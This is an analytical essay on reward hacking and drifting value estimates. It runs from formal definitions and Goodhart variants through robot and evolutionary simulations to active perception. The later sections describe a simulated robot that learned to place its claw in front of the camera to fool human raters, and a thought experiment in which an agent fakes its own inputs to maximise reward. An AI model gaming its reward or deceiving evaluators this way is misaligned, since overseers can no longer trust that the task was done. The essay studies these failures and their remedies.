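Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a formal definition of reward hacking on the same contrast between starting data and later behaviour. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earned. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition, which is close to the four conditions listed earlier. Laidlaw and colleagues include proxies written by hand as well as learned ones. One of their examples is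 average traffic speed, which correlates with shorter journeys as long as people drive in the usual way.

Tests of the definition covered simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and a language model trained from human preferences. In all four, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Optimising the proxy broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than under the base policy. The tests used benchmark environments already known for reward hacking, so they show that the definition fits known cases but give little evidence of how common the problem is.

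Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied the problem more broadly in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids, cliffs, trees and random networks of states. In each world, they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward in varying proportions to make proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell.

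That percentage measures something milder than the failure here, because a fall from a peak can still leave the agent better off than at the start. Random rewards are also a poor guide to the errors of trained networks. Karwowski and colleagues also explain the shape of the curve. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes it a point in a many-sided solid. Each reward defines a direction in which it increases. Training on a proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. From inside the solid, this also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two rewards' directions is less than 90 degrees. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it can only slide along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. An already well-trained agent tends to start near the surface, so it may not get the initial improvement.

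In these worlds the agent sees the full state, so there are no aliased readings whose meaning could change. Counting states instead of readings turns both parts of the gap into the same problem. The light-seeking robot's estimator gives the same value to every position with the light on the left, whatever the distance. Its estimates for individual positions were wrong from the beginning, and the errors cancelled only because of how often the robot was in each position. But the robot cannot observe its position, and engineers who test an estimate on readings will not notice errors that cancel in this way.

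### Which variants of Goodhart's law these are

Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it and describes a regulator who steers a system by a measure that stands in for a goal. Here the regulator is the training process, the measure is the value estimate, and the goal is success.

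Changed meanings fit the mechanism that Manheim and Garrabrant call causal, in which the regulator's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. In their example, a builder uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, but if enough go up in one area, they slow the wind and the model no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this can happen even with no uncertainty and no misunderstanding of the original relationship, as the calculation with e = q also shows.

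The causal mechanism can be divided further, and the robot comes closest to the case in which someone intervenes on a link between the goal and the measure. Here the link is the robot's circling, which happened only near the light until selection changed the steering. In general, such an intervention may raise the measure without affecting the goal. In the robot, it also interfered with reaching the light, because the same wheels have to keep the light on the robot's left and carry the robot to it.

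Failure on unfamiliar inputs is called extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the system out of the region where people observed the relationship. Sometimes the model is too simple. A straight line, for instance, can fit a gentle curve well over a short range and miss it badly further along. Sometimes the relationship itself differs outside that region, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that "typical" outputs avoid extremal Goodhart. Staying with typical inputs does not protect against the causal mechanism, however, because the light-seeking robot failed on entirely typical readings.

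The other two mechanisms matter less for this robot. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high measure also selects for lucky errors. If the measure is the goal plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, something that scores 10 points above average on the measure is expected to be only 5 points above average on the goal, which is still an improvement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. When they are common enough, pushing the measure further does harm. Such errors matter for critics because training picks out the highest of many noisy values.

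Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. The light-seeking robot has no goals that conflict with the selection process and no model of the estimator with which to exploit it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also set this mechanism aside for the language models it studied, arguing that they were not capable enough but warning that later ones might be. The paper's example of the causal mechanism is a reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Training then produces longer answers that are no better. The distant orbit shows that the causal mechanism can also make behaviour much worse.

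The classification is not always clear. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term causal Goodhart when the regulator intervenes, and extremal Goodhart when it selects among existing states. The genetic algorithm selected among robots, and each robot's steering intervened in what its sensors received. Someone who treats the robots as the units could therefore call the failure a change of regime rather than causal Goodhart. The decomposition into d and q gives the same answer under either label.

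### What happens if engineers keep refitting the estimate

If a frozen estimate goes out of date, engineers can refit it to data from the new policy, train the policy again, and repeat. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses where repeated refitting leads. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

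The distribution of cases that a model faces, D(θ), depends on the model's parameters θ. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), so refitting on that data returns the same model. They call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. Stable and optimal models are generally different.

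"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The last term is the prediction's influence on the coin. The frequency of X never changes, so the model affects q but not d. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0, repeated refitting moves θ to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and it settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. When X is +1, this stable model correctly predicts heads with probability 0.75, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The model with the lowest average squared error has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.33. It is miscalibrated, predicting 0.83 when X is +1 and the true probability is 0.77, but its error is only about 0.183 because it makes the coin more predictable.

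Refitting does not always settle on a stable model. If the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, the refitted prediction jumps between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting does settle if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved everywhere and the data respond only weakly to the model. The strength of that response, ε, must be less than γ/β, where γ is the least curvature of the loss and β limits how fast its slope can change. If the loss also changes by at most L_z per unit change in the data, stable and optimal models lie within 2L_zε/γ of each other. The loss of a deep neural network does not generally have that curvature, so these results offer no guarantee for a reward model that takes images as input. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which stable points are arbitrarily worse than optimal ones, and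 even one in which the search for a stable point ends at the worst possible model.

The robot in the invented light-seeking example can also get stuck after refitting. Suppose engineers refit the estimator using only data from the distant orbit, and it outputs 0.1 for the left sensor alone and 0 for readings that never occur there. Only orbiting is now rewarded, so further training keeps the robot in its orbit, far from the light, even though the estimate is calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces". If the engineers had kept the old value of 0.5 for both sensors, the robot would have received more reward for facing the light, and driving straight ahead would probably have taken it there. Whether refitting helps this robot depends on what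 the estimator outputs for readings that the robot no longer meets.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends Perdomo and colleagues' work on predictors to policies that change both the rewards and how the world responds to actions. Its method optimises the policy while holding the current rewards and responses fixed, then updates these and repeats. Under suitable assumptions, it converges to a stable policy. If engineers refit a value estimator to every new policy, the estimate q_π(o) is a reward for each reading o that changes with the policy. A performatively optimal policy then maximises Σₒ d_π(o) q_π(o), which equals J, whereas a stable policy is only one that would not change if optimised against its own refitted estimate.

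Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality. Their algorithm compares slightly different policies and evaluates each one under the rewards and responses it causes. This recovers the missing term, because each policy's own q enters the comparison. However, the algorithm has to measure how well each policy actually performs, which a frozen estimate was supposed to make unnecessary. Their convergence proof requires that every policy visits every state often enough, and that a term added to the reward to keep the policy varied outweighs the environment's response.

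This literature mostly deals with people who react, such as the users of a recommender system or the pedestrians around a self-driving car. But nobody reacts to the light-seeking robot. The value of its readings depends on its policy because they leave out the distance. A prediction can also be performative without anyone trying to maximise it, since a bank that predicts default risk doesn't aim for high risk. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore denies that the field just repackages Goodhart's law.

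### When the failure cannot occur

The decomposition shows that the failure cannot occur if two conditions hold. First, the reading must determine success regardless of the policy, so that q(o) stays the same when behaviour changes and the missing term is zero. Second, the estimate must equal q(o) for every reading that the agent could reach during training, including those that the starting policy never produces. Jₑ and J are then equal for every policy, so one cannot rise while the other falls. Perdomo and colleagues make the corresponding point about prediction, that stable and optimal models coincide if the data do not depend on the model.

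Small errors are tolerable if they are small everywhere. Suppose e(o) is within 0.05 of q(o) for every reading under every policy that training can reach. Then J and Jₑ never differ by more than 0.05. If the estimate rises by 0.15, true success must rise by at least 0.05, because the estimate could be 0.05 too low before training and 0.05 too high afterwards. We can't conclude this if the error of 0.05 was measured only on the starting policy's data.

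A position sensor in a drawer's slide comes close to meeting both conditions, because a reading of 20 centimetres means the drawer is open 20 centimetres, however the arm moved. An image from a wrist camera usually does not, because the arm can block the view or cast a shadow. Some readings become less ambiguous when the estimate is based on several in a row, but what a sequence indicates can still depend on how the agent moves.

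The task strictly requires only that the estimate rank policies in the same order as true success does. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, for agents that see the full state, the angle between two rewards is zero if and only if both rank all policies in the same order. For example, an estimate that is always half of true success is badly calibrated, but training on it does no harm because it ranks every policy correctly.

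## Can a value system be separate from the behaviour it judges?

An engineer can fit a drawer with a sensor whose readings mean the same thing however the arm moves. Rohde and Di Paolo doubted that evolution could build anything comparable into a brain. They used their light-seeking robot to argue against Edelman's view that value systems are separate from the mechanisms that produce behaviour.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

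1. A signal may track success only because of how the agent currently behaves.
2. Reinforcing behaviour with that signal changes the behaviour, and so can change what the signal indicates.
3. The rest of the agent has no standard of its own, so it cannot detect the change or correct it.
4. A separate value system can therefore guide learning only if its signal has a meaning that was settled in advance and that the agent's behaviour cannot alter.

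Rohde and Di Paolo argue that a value system that meets this last requirement would have the weaknesses of older artificial intelligence programs that worked from hand-written rules. It would be rigid, depend on dedicated input and output channels, and cope only with situations someone had foreseen. An animal with such a system could not form new values in circumstances its ancestors never met. They also doubt that one part of a body could stay exempt from development while the body constantly replaces its own material.

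### Rutkowska's earlier objection

The developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska criticised value systems in a 1997 conference paper, *What's Value Worth?*. According to Rohde and Di Paolo, she thought flexible behaviour needs "some more general purpose style of value" than a built-in module can offer, even if such modules work in particular cases. She asked whether the value system was a "vestigial ghost in the machine", a remnant of the inner controller that this school of robotics had wanted to remove.

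Pfeifer and Scheier, who recommended value systems, had seen a related problem, the trade-off between specific and general values. A specific value such as "the hand is near the target" can train reaching but little else. The general value "staying alive is good" covers everything an animal does but gives it almost no guidance on which muscle to move next.

This is a different problem from semantic drift. Rutkowska, Pfeifer and Scheier were concerned with how much an agent can learn from a value system, whereas Rohde and Di Paolo's experiment tests whether the meaning of the value signal stays the same. A very specific signal can be stable, as the drawer sensor's is, but the light-seeking robot's estimator drifted even though it was about as specific as a value system can get.

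Rutkowska also complained of "buck passing to evolution", because crediting evolution with the right values doesn't explain how they work. But some inborn standard is hard to avoid, as *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) explains. If an animal learns by evaluating its actions, and also learns how to evaluate them, that second kind of learning needs its own evaluation. The regress ends only if at least one evaluation is not learned. This leaves open what form the inborn standard takes and whether it has to sit in a separate part of the brain.

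### A contradiction, or only a risk?

In 2006, Rohde and Di Paolo called an "embodied value system" a *contradictio in adjecto*, a contradiction in terms. A value system's signal drifts when the system is part of the sensorimotor loop, and they no longer count the system as embodied if its meaning is protected from that drift. They extended this conclusion to every model that separates the mechanisms that generate meaning from those that generate behaviour.

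A year later, Di Paolo and colleagues described the same experiment and concluded that value systems are "not guaranteed to work without taking on board further premises". The main one is that the system can estimate performance independently of the feedback between judgement and behaviour. They also called the robot's decay "hardly surprising", which suggests they did not see it as evidence that a separate value system is impossible.

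The experiment supports the 2007 version. One robot is enough to show that an inner signal can track success and still be unfit to learn from, but not that all such signals are unfit. Rohde and Di Paolo also cite earlier simulations by Yamauchi and Beer and by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey, in which a single network with fixed connections both controlled a robot's movements and changed its behaviour with experience. These simulations show that learning does not require a separate structure, but Rohde and Di Paolo acknowledge that they don't rule one out.

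In their 2007 paper, Di Paolo and colleagues compare locating value in a brain structure to saying that a car's speed is in the gas pedal. They also imagine a mutation in a gene that makes an animal value food. If a value module alone determined what was good, the mutation could make poison good for the mutant, even though the poison would eventually kill it. They find this implication strange and conclude that food is good because of how the whole organism works.

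The objective does seem to be separate from the behaviour it judges, since a mutation in a module cannot make poison nourishing. But a learning signal only estimates the objective, and a mutation can make that estimate wrong. Batali and Grundy explain that an animal whose evaluation favours harmful actions will tend to perform them and will be less likely to pass on its genes.

Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "value". Rohde and Di Paolo accept that brains contain structures like the proposed value systems and that these play an important part in adaptation, but they reject the claim that such structures are "loci of meaning". One can agree with them and still train on the signal. A drawer sensor's reading has no meaning by itself either, because it depends on somebody having fixed the sensor to the slide, but it is safe to train on as long as the arm does not alter that connection.

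### How much a signal depends on current behaviour

The light-seeking robot's sensors could not measure distance, so its estimator depended on its steering about as heavily as an estimator could. Evolution had also tested each estimator only on the behaviour of the robot that carried it, so it did not select for estimators that would have stayed accurate under different steering.

In Edelman's theory, animals learn from their value systems and then reproduce or fail to, so natural selection acts on the behaviour that results from the learning. A value system that ruined an animal's foraging within a few weeks would tend to disappear. Rohde and Di Paolo's experiment lacked this selection pressure because they evolved their estimator first and used it for reinforcement afterwards. I think this is the most serious difference between their experiment and the theory they criticise, though anyone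 defending a theory that relies on this pressure still has to show that it is strong enough.

Some signals, such as pain and sweetness, depend much less on how the agent moves. Pain usually accompanies damage to the body, whichever movement caused it. Di Paolo and colleagues mention a bacterium that swims towards saccharine as it would towards sugar, although the saccharine does not feed it. The bacterium makes this mistake because the water contains an unusual substance. In water that contains only sugar, sweetness would indicate sugar however the bacterium swam.

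Restricting what learning can change might also protect a signal, but only if the things it can still change don't affect what the signal indicates. In the simplified calculation for the light-seeking robot, changing speed alone would alter what the signal indicates. A robot that moved five times as fast but turned at the same rate would spend more of its approach with only the left sensor on, so its average estimate at a given distance would rise. Its final circle would have a radius of 50 units instead of 10.

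### Whether the rest of the agent can notice

Rohde and Di Paolo describe everything outside the value system as "value-agnostic". This was true of their robot, which had one value estimate and nothing to compare it with. An animal that also senses hunger can compare the two signals. If a light-seeking animal needed light to feed, and its value estimate for light stayed high while it grew hungrier, the mismatch would be evidence that one of the signals no longer tracked what it used to.

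Sporns and Edelman had allowed for something like this when they suggested that different value systems might interact or form hierarchies. Rohde and Di Paolo quote the suggestion in a footnote and reply that a "magic master value system" to keep the others in order would only move the problem. That is a fair objection to a master system that itself needs interpreting, but a falling energy store needs little interpretation. It is close to an outcome measurement, because an animal that runs out of energy dies whatever its other signals indicate.

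The worry about new values also has a partial answer. Di Paolo and colleagues cite experiments from 1969 in which blind people learned to perceive visually through a camera that drove an array of stimulators on the skin. They ask what built-in mechanism could have given visual meaning to a tickle. Probably none did so directly, but an inborn value system need not score every new sensation if learning can attach value to it, as a dog comes to value a bell that regularly precedes food. However, values acquired this way are learned predictions, and they can again depend on the animal's behaviour.

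### A fixed value system that worked

In 1995, Paul Verschure and colleagues, including Sporns and Edelman, published a study of classical conditioning, the kind of learning in which a dog comes to associate a bell with food, in a real robot. Rohde and Di Paolo cite the study as a case in which designers made an experiment rigid enough to fix the value signal's meaning. Di Paolo and colleagues accept that learning from such a signal then works as intended, and point to the robot's limited range of behaviour.

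A separate value system is possible, at least in a robot that can do only a few things. The value signal has few chances to change its meaning when the repertoire is small, so success in such a robot is weak evidence about one with more freedom.

Behaviour can change a value signal's reading without changing what the reading means. The reading has to respond to behaviour, or it could not register success. The drawer sensor's reading rises when the arm pulls, so the sensor is part of the closed loop, but the meaning of its reading stays fixed. The light-seeking robot's estimator was wired separately from the steering, yet the robot's behaviour could still change what the estimator's output meant. Separate wiring is therefore neither the problem nor the remedy, and the claimed contradiction arises only if we assume that behaviour can change the meaning of any signal in the loop.

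### Simulations in which evaluation evolves

Some simulations include the selection pressure that Rohde and Di Paolo left out. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes simulated agents whose only feedback was natural selection. Each agent had two neural networks. An action network chose the agent's movements and changed as the agent learned, while an evaluation network scored the agent's situation and stayed fixed for life. Both networks started with inherited connections, so evolution could gradually improve the agents' goals as well as their reflexes.

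In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world as a 100-by-100 grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. After each move, the agent compares its new evaluation with the previous one. Learning makes the action more likely in the same circumstances if the evaluation rose, and less likely if it fell. In this report's terms, the evaluation network is a frozen estimate during each lifetime, and evolution revises it between lifetimes.

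Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better at producing surviving populations than either was alone. The original paper gave few settings and no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each variant, stopping after 2,000 steps if any agents were still alive. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted 1,075 steps on average. Those with learning alone lasted 1,015, and those with evolution alone lasted 837, slightly less than the 864 for agents that moved at random.

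These figures confirm the advantage of the combination, but they are poor evidence that the evaluation networks were accurate. Agents with fixed random networks lasted 905 steps. Agents that learned without inheritance lasted about 110 steps longer, even though evolution presumably had no chance to shape their evaluation networks. Perhaps almost any change of behaviour helps an agent that would otherwise keep walking into a wall, since ten collisions are enough to kill it.

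Ackley and Littman also ran one well-adapted population far beyond their original time limit, and it eventually died out. They connect the extinction with what they call shielding, in which good inborn behaviour can protect a bad evaluation from natural selection. If agents are born avoiding carnivores, those with an inaccurate evaluation of carnivores survive about as well as the rest, so mutations in the evaluation accumulate. Shielding differs from semantic drift because the evaluation itself changes. Selection still cannot be relied on to keep an evaluation accurate once agents no longer need it. The 2,000-step limit in the newer study is too short to show how often populations die out this way.

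Batali and Grundy used simpler worlds to see when an evolved evaluation helps. Each world had 16 states and four actions, and each state added −1, 0 or +1 to an agent's fitness. In the design closest to Ackley and Littman's, a fixed reinforcement network scored the state that followed each action. A score above 0.5 made the action more likely in future, and a lower score made it less likely. The agents never received the fitness values, so learning could help only if evolution had made the scores useful. The table gives average fitness after 200 generations, over ten runs. In each round of learning, an agent goes through all 16 states once.

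| World | Without learning | 100 rounds of learning | 500 rounds of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Separating judgement from behaviour was an advantage in small-world, the only world where learning reliably helped. There, it is fairly easy to work out which states are good and where each action leads, but harder to go straight from a state to the best action. Evolution could solve one of the two easier problems and lifetime learning the other. In the remaining worlds, dividing the task did not make it easier. Learners also had a handicap, because their fitness included the mistakes they made while learning.

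The evaluations that evolved there were not very accurate. Their correlation with true fitness levelled off at a little over 0.7, but some of the errors were useful. In one agent, the reinforcement network scored state 14 at 0.745, although that state's true fitness is 0. From state 12, two of the four actions lead to a state worth −1, and none leads to a state worth +1. By overrating state 14, the network trained the agent to go there from state 12 and avoid the harmful state. Evolution had selected the network for the behaviour it produced after training, and a more accurate score would not necessarily have trained the agent better.

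Another design is closer to Rohde and Di Paolo's concern because its evaluation depended on a part of the agent that changed during learning. A model network learned to predict the next state, and the fixed reinforcement network scored the prediction. In one agent from small-world, the model network almost always predicted one of the upper eight states, even when the true next state was among the lower eight. The reinforcement network gave very low scores to states 0 and 4, which are both worth +1, but this did no harm because the model network never predicted them. The reinforcement network would have been a bad guide if it had been taken out of this agent and given accurate predictions. It still worked reasonably well with this model network, even as the model network learned, because evolution had selected the two together. The parallel with Rohde and Di Paolo's concern is not exact, because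 here the scores selected actions directly instead of reinforcing them.

Batali and Grundy's results also fit the idea of shielding. In some runs, they stopped one type of agent from inheriting its action preferences, so it could improve only by learning. Its evaluations then became more accurate than those of agents that could inherit good behaviour.

Neither set of simulations fully answers the case of the light-seeking robot. Batali and Grundy's agents sensed the complete state of their world, so the meaning of a sensor reading could not change when their behaviour changed. Ackley and Littman's agents sensed only part of their world, but they also sensed their own health and energy, which determined whether they lived and reproduced. Batali and Grundy point out that this made evaluation fairly simple. A better test would give a robot ambiguous sensors and no such direct signal, let it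 learn from an inherited estimator, and select estimators by how well the robot performed after learning. If good estimators still failed to evolve, Rohde and Di Paolo's case would be much stronger.

### A robot guided by internal stability

Di Paolo and colleagues prefer a design in which no part of the robot is dedicated to judging. Their example is a light-seeking robot that Di Paolo described in 2000. Its neurons are *homeostatic*, meaning that each acts to keep its own activity within a target range. A neuron changes its connections when its activity leaves the range and stops when the activity returns. The idea comes from the homeostat, a machine built by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. Artificial evolution selected the robot both for approaching lights and for keeping its neurons within range.

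Di Paolo then swapped the robot's left and right sensors. At first the robot moved away from lights, but over time its connections changed and it approached them again, although evolution had never exposed it to swapped sensors. Di Paolo and colleagues explain that the swap disturbed the neurons as well as the behaviour, and that the connections kept changing until the neurons were stable again. By then the robot was using its sensors in a new way.

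Small changes to the steering were enough to destroy light-seeking in the robot with the value estimator, but here a large change to the body disrupted it only temporarily.

One reason may be that a homeostatic robot stops changing when it reaches its target range, whereas selection for a high estimate never stops. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, the wide circle beat the tight one, with an average estimate of 0.80 against 0.75. A robot already steering in the tight circle would have kept it if it changed its steering only when the average fell below 0.7. But if damage forced this robot to search for new steering, it could just as well settle on the wide circle, since both averages are above 0.7.

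Internal stability is therefore also a proxy. Keeping neurons within a target range does not inherently require a robot to be near a light, and Di Paolo and colleagues state that evolution linked the two. The target range is also an inborn standard, so it ends the regress that Batali and Grundy describe in much the same way as a value system does. But here many neurons apply the standard locally, and no single output represents success.

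The homeostatic robot is open to the same objection as the light-seeking robot's estimator. Evolution selected for robots that approached lights with stable neurons. It did not directly select for neurons that became unstable whenever a robot failed in a way that never came up during evolution. A robot could in principle sit still in the dark with all its neurons in range, and nothing would cause it to change. Swapping the sensors did cause instability, so the connection between failure and instability held for at least one unfamiliar failure.

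Di Paolo and colleagues have a stronger case for living things. They define value by how a situation affects a fragile process that keeps itself going, and their main example is metabolism. If the objective is for the metabolism to continue, its continuing is not a proxy for anything. But they also require an organism to monitor its own state and act while it can still recover, and whatever it monitors can mislead it. The case is weaker still for the robot, which does not die when its neurons leave their range. It would be useful to know how often robots with swapped sensors regain stable neurons without returning to the light, but Di Paolo and colleagues describe only a robot that regained stability and returned to the light.

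## How active perception supports or corrupts the estimate

The light-seeking robot could not move its sensors without moving its whole body. A robot with a camera on its wrist or on a motorised mount can, so training can change where it looks as well as what it does. A movable camera can make success easier to estimate, because the robot can look at whatever the estimate depends on. It also gives the robot another way to raise the estimate without doing the task.

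### What a camera movement can do

Suppose a robot pours coffee into a straight-sided mug, and its value estimate relies on camera images to determine how full the mug is. From the side, the camera shows only the outside of the mug. If the robot raises its wrist and looks straight down, the coffee comes into view, so the movement supplies information the estimate needs.

Now suppose the robot always holds the camera 30 centimetres above the bottom of the mug. If the coffee is 1 centimetre deep, its surface is 29 centimetres from the lens. If the coffee is 9 centimetres deep, its surface is 21 centimetres away and looks about 1.4 times as wide. The width of the surface in the image therefore indicates how full the mug is, but only because the robot keeps the camera at that height. The light-seeking robot's scanning and circling gave its readings a meaning in much the same way.

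If training reinforces actions that make the coffee's surface look wide, the robot can score well without pouring any coffee by lowering the camera 8 centimetres over a nearly empty mug. The coffee is then 21 centimetres away and looks exactly as wide as it would in a nearly full mug seen from the original camera height.

A single movement can have more than one of these effects. Lowering the camera might also help the robot see through steam, so watching the arm alone would not reveal why training had favoured the movement. An estimator that also used the width of the mug's rim could work out the camera's height and correct for it, but its training would not have rewarded that correction if all the training images came from one height.

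### Why a movable sensor destabilises a critic

The term "perceptual aliasing" comes from research on movable sensors. In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, Whitehead and Ballard (1991) treat an agent's reading as depending on both the state of the world and the configuration of its sensors, so one state can produce many readings. They distinguish overt actions, which change the world, from perceptual actions, which change only the sensor configuration.

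A row of eight positions, s0 to s6 and a goal, illustrates the effect of aliasing. Entering the goal earns 5,000, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.8. The best policy is to move right everywhere. Every position has its own reading except s2 and s5, which share one.

Suppose the agent starts every trial at s0, always moves right, and trains its critic after each step on the critic's own prediction for the next position. The critic's values then settle at the numbers in the last column.

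| Position | True value | Critic's value |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | 1,311 | 1,720 |
| s1 | 1,638 | 2,151 |
| s2 (looks like s5) | 2,048 | 2,688 |
| s3 | 2,560 | 1,720 |
| s4 | 3,200 | 2,151 |
| s5 (looks like s2) | 4,000 | 2,688 |
| s6 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The true values rise all the way to the goal, but the critic's values have a false peak at s2, which Whitehead and Ballard call an "aberrational maximum". From s3, a step left leads to a reading worth 2,688 and a step right to one worth 2,151. An agent that starts with the best possible policy but then follows its critic will turn back at s3 and shuttle between s2 and s3 without reaching the goal.

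This critic keeps learning, so the error does not last. Once the agent stops reaching s5, the shared reading comes only from s2, so its value falls. The false peak disappears and the agent can head for the goal again, but then the peak returns. Whitehead and Ballard conclude that the system oscillates between policies without settling. If the critic were frozen, the agent would stay stuck.

The critic goes wrong because it learns from its own predictions. Since s4 leads to the shared reading, the critic can value s4 at only 0.8 times as much as that reading, so s4 always looks worse. Averaging over the two positions does not fully explain the failure, because a calibrated estimate would give the shared reading the average of 2,048 and 4,000. That average is 3,024, less than the 3,200 at s4, so the agent would still move right. However, a calibrated average would also turn the agent back in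 this example if each step of delay multiplied the value by less than about 0.62.

A movable sensor makes aliasing more common, because the agent can point it at something irrelevant. For example, almost any two states look alike through a camera facing the wall. Whitehead and Ballard point out that the agent has to look at the right objects to learn the task, but has to know something about the task to tell which objects those are. However, a movable sensor usually also has some configuration in which the states look different.

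### Checking a view against what happens next

Whitehead and Ballard's remedy is a perceptual subcycle. After each overt action, the agent makes four perceptual actions, which give it up to five views of the same world state. It takes the highest value among these views as the state's value. It then usually chooses the overt action with the highest score in any view.

Without a further check, this procedure would favour whichever view the critic overestimated most. Whitehead and Ballard therefore hold the view that gives the chosen action its highest score responsible for each decision. They compare this score with the reward that follows plus the discounted value of the next state. If the score was too high, they reset it to zero. Otherwise, they update it as usual. The scores of the other views change more slowly.

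In a deterministic world, an agent can learn to choose informative views by seeking high value estimates. If a view looks the same near the goal and far from it, the agent will eventually find that view's estimate too high and lower it. A view that identifies the state correctly can keep its high estimate, as long as the later states on the way to the goal also have reliable views. High estimates therefore come to mark unambiguous views.

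The agent was tested on a simulated pile of four blocks, one of them green, and was rewarded for picking up the green one. It had two movable markers, each of which gave it the features of one block, such as its colour and how many blocks lay on top of it. To know how much unstacking remained, the agent had to keep a marker on the green block. It could take at most 30 overt actions per pile. Averaged over 200 runs of 1,000 piles each, the number of actions it took per pile fell from nearly 30 to just under 12. By the end it failed on fewer than 5 per cent of all piles, and on about 10 per cent of those with three blocks on top of the green one.

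Whitehead and Ballard had first tried a milder method that lowers the score of any reading whose returns vary widely. It performed poorly on this task, partly because the measured variation depends on the policy. If the agent currently gets an ambiguous reading in only one of the states that can produce it, the returns hardly vary and the reading looks reliable.

The subcycle requires that each state have at least one unambiguous view and that the same action always have the same result. If a stack topples by chance, the agent may reset a correct score, which can set off further resets in earlier states. After 1,000 piles, the agent still overestimated in about 45 per cent of its decisions in the hardest states. The method also depends on a reward that misleading sensor readings cannot trigger. In the block task, the simulator gave the reward only when the agent actually held the green block.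 If the reward had been based on the agent's view, a misleading view could have confirmed its own high score.

### The claw in front of the camera

In 2017 a simulated robot learned to produce a misleading view while training on a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of clips. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) explains that the algorithm kept requesting comparisons where it was most uncertain and refitting the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour.

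One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the people judging the clips, because a flat image does not show how far apart two things are along the line of sight.

The reward model was fitted to these judgements, so it learned to give high scores to the false grasp. It could have predicted the evaluators' choices perfectly and still been wrong about grasping. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on only about 0.1 per cent of the agent's interactions and the reward model scored the rest, so their mistake spread to interactions they had not judged. Refitting the model might not have corrected the error, because the same people would have judged the new clips from the same misleading images.

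OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The evaluators could then tell a claw around the object from a claw in front of it, and prefer the real grasp. More comparisons of the original images would not have removed this ambiguity.

This case differs from the light-seeking robot's decline in two ways. First, the agent began with random behaviour, and OpenAI does not mention that it could grasp before it learned the trick, so it may never have acquired that skill. Second, the camera stayed still, and the robot changed the image by moving its arm into the line of sight, so a fixed camera does not protect an estimate if the arm can block the view.

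*QT-Opt* (2018) describes a system that learns to grasp from camera images and checks each attempt by comparing two pictures of the bin. After the attempt, the arm moves out of the camera's view and the camera takes the first picture. The robot then tries to drop whatever it is holding into the bin, and the camera takes the second. If the pictures differ by more than a threshold, the attempt earns a reward of 1. This check prevents the robot from earning the reward by merely hovering its claw in front of an object, because it would have nothing to drop and the two pictures would be nearly identical.

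This check also made mistakes. Three of the 28 failures it recorded for a policy with a 96 per cent success rate were in fact successful grasps, and it may miss small objects in general. Such errors waste some good attempts but do not reinforce bad ones. But the analysis covered only recorded failures, so it could not show how often the check wrongly recorded a success.

### Is choosing a view different from falsifying one?

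Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an extreme version of this problem in 2011. In their thought experiment, an agent can use a *delusion box*, a device between it and the world, to replace its inputs with any others it chooses. They argued that an agent that maximises reward would use the box to give itself the highest possible reward, and that an agent that tries to make its inputs predictable would use it too. An agent that seeks knowledge would not, because it would learn nothing about the world from invented inputs.

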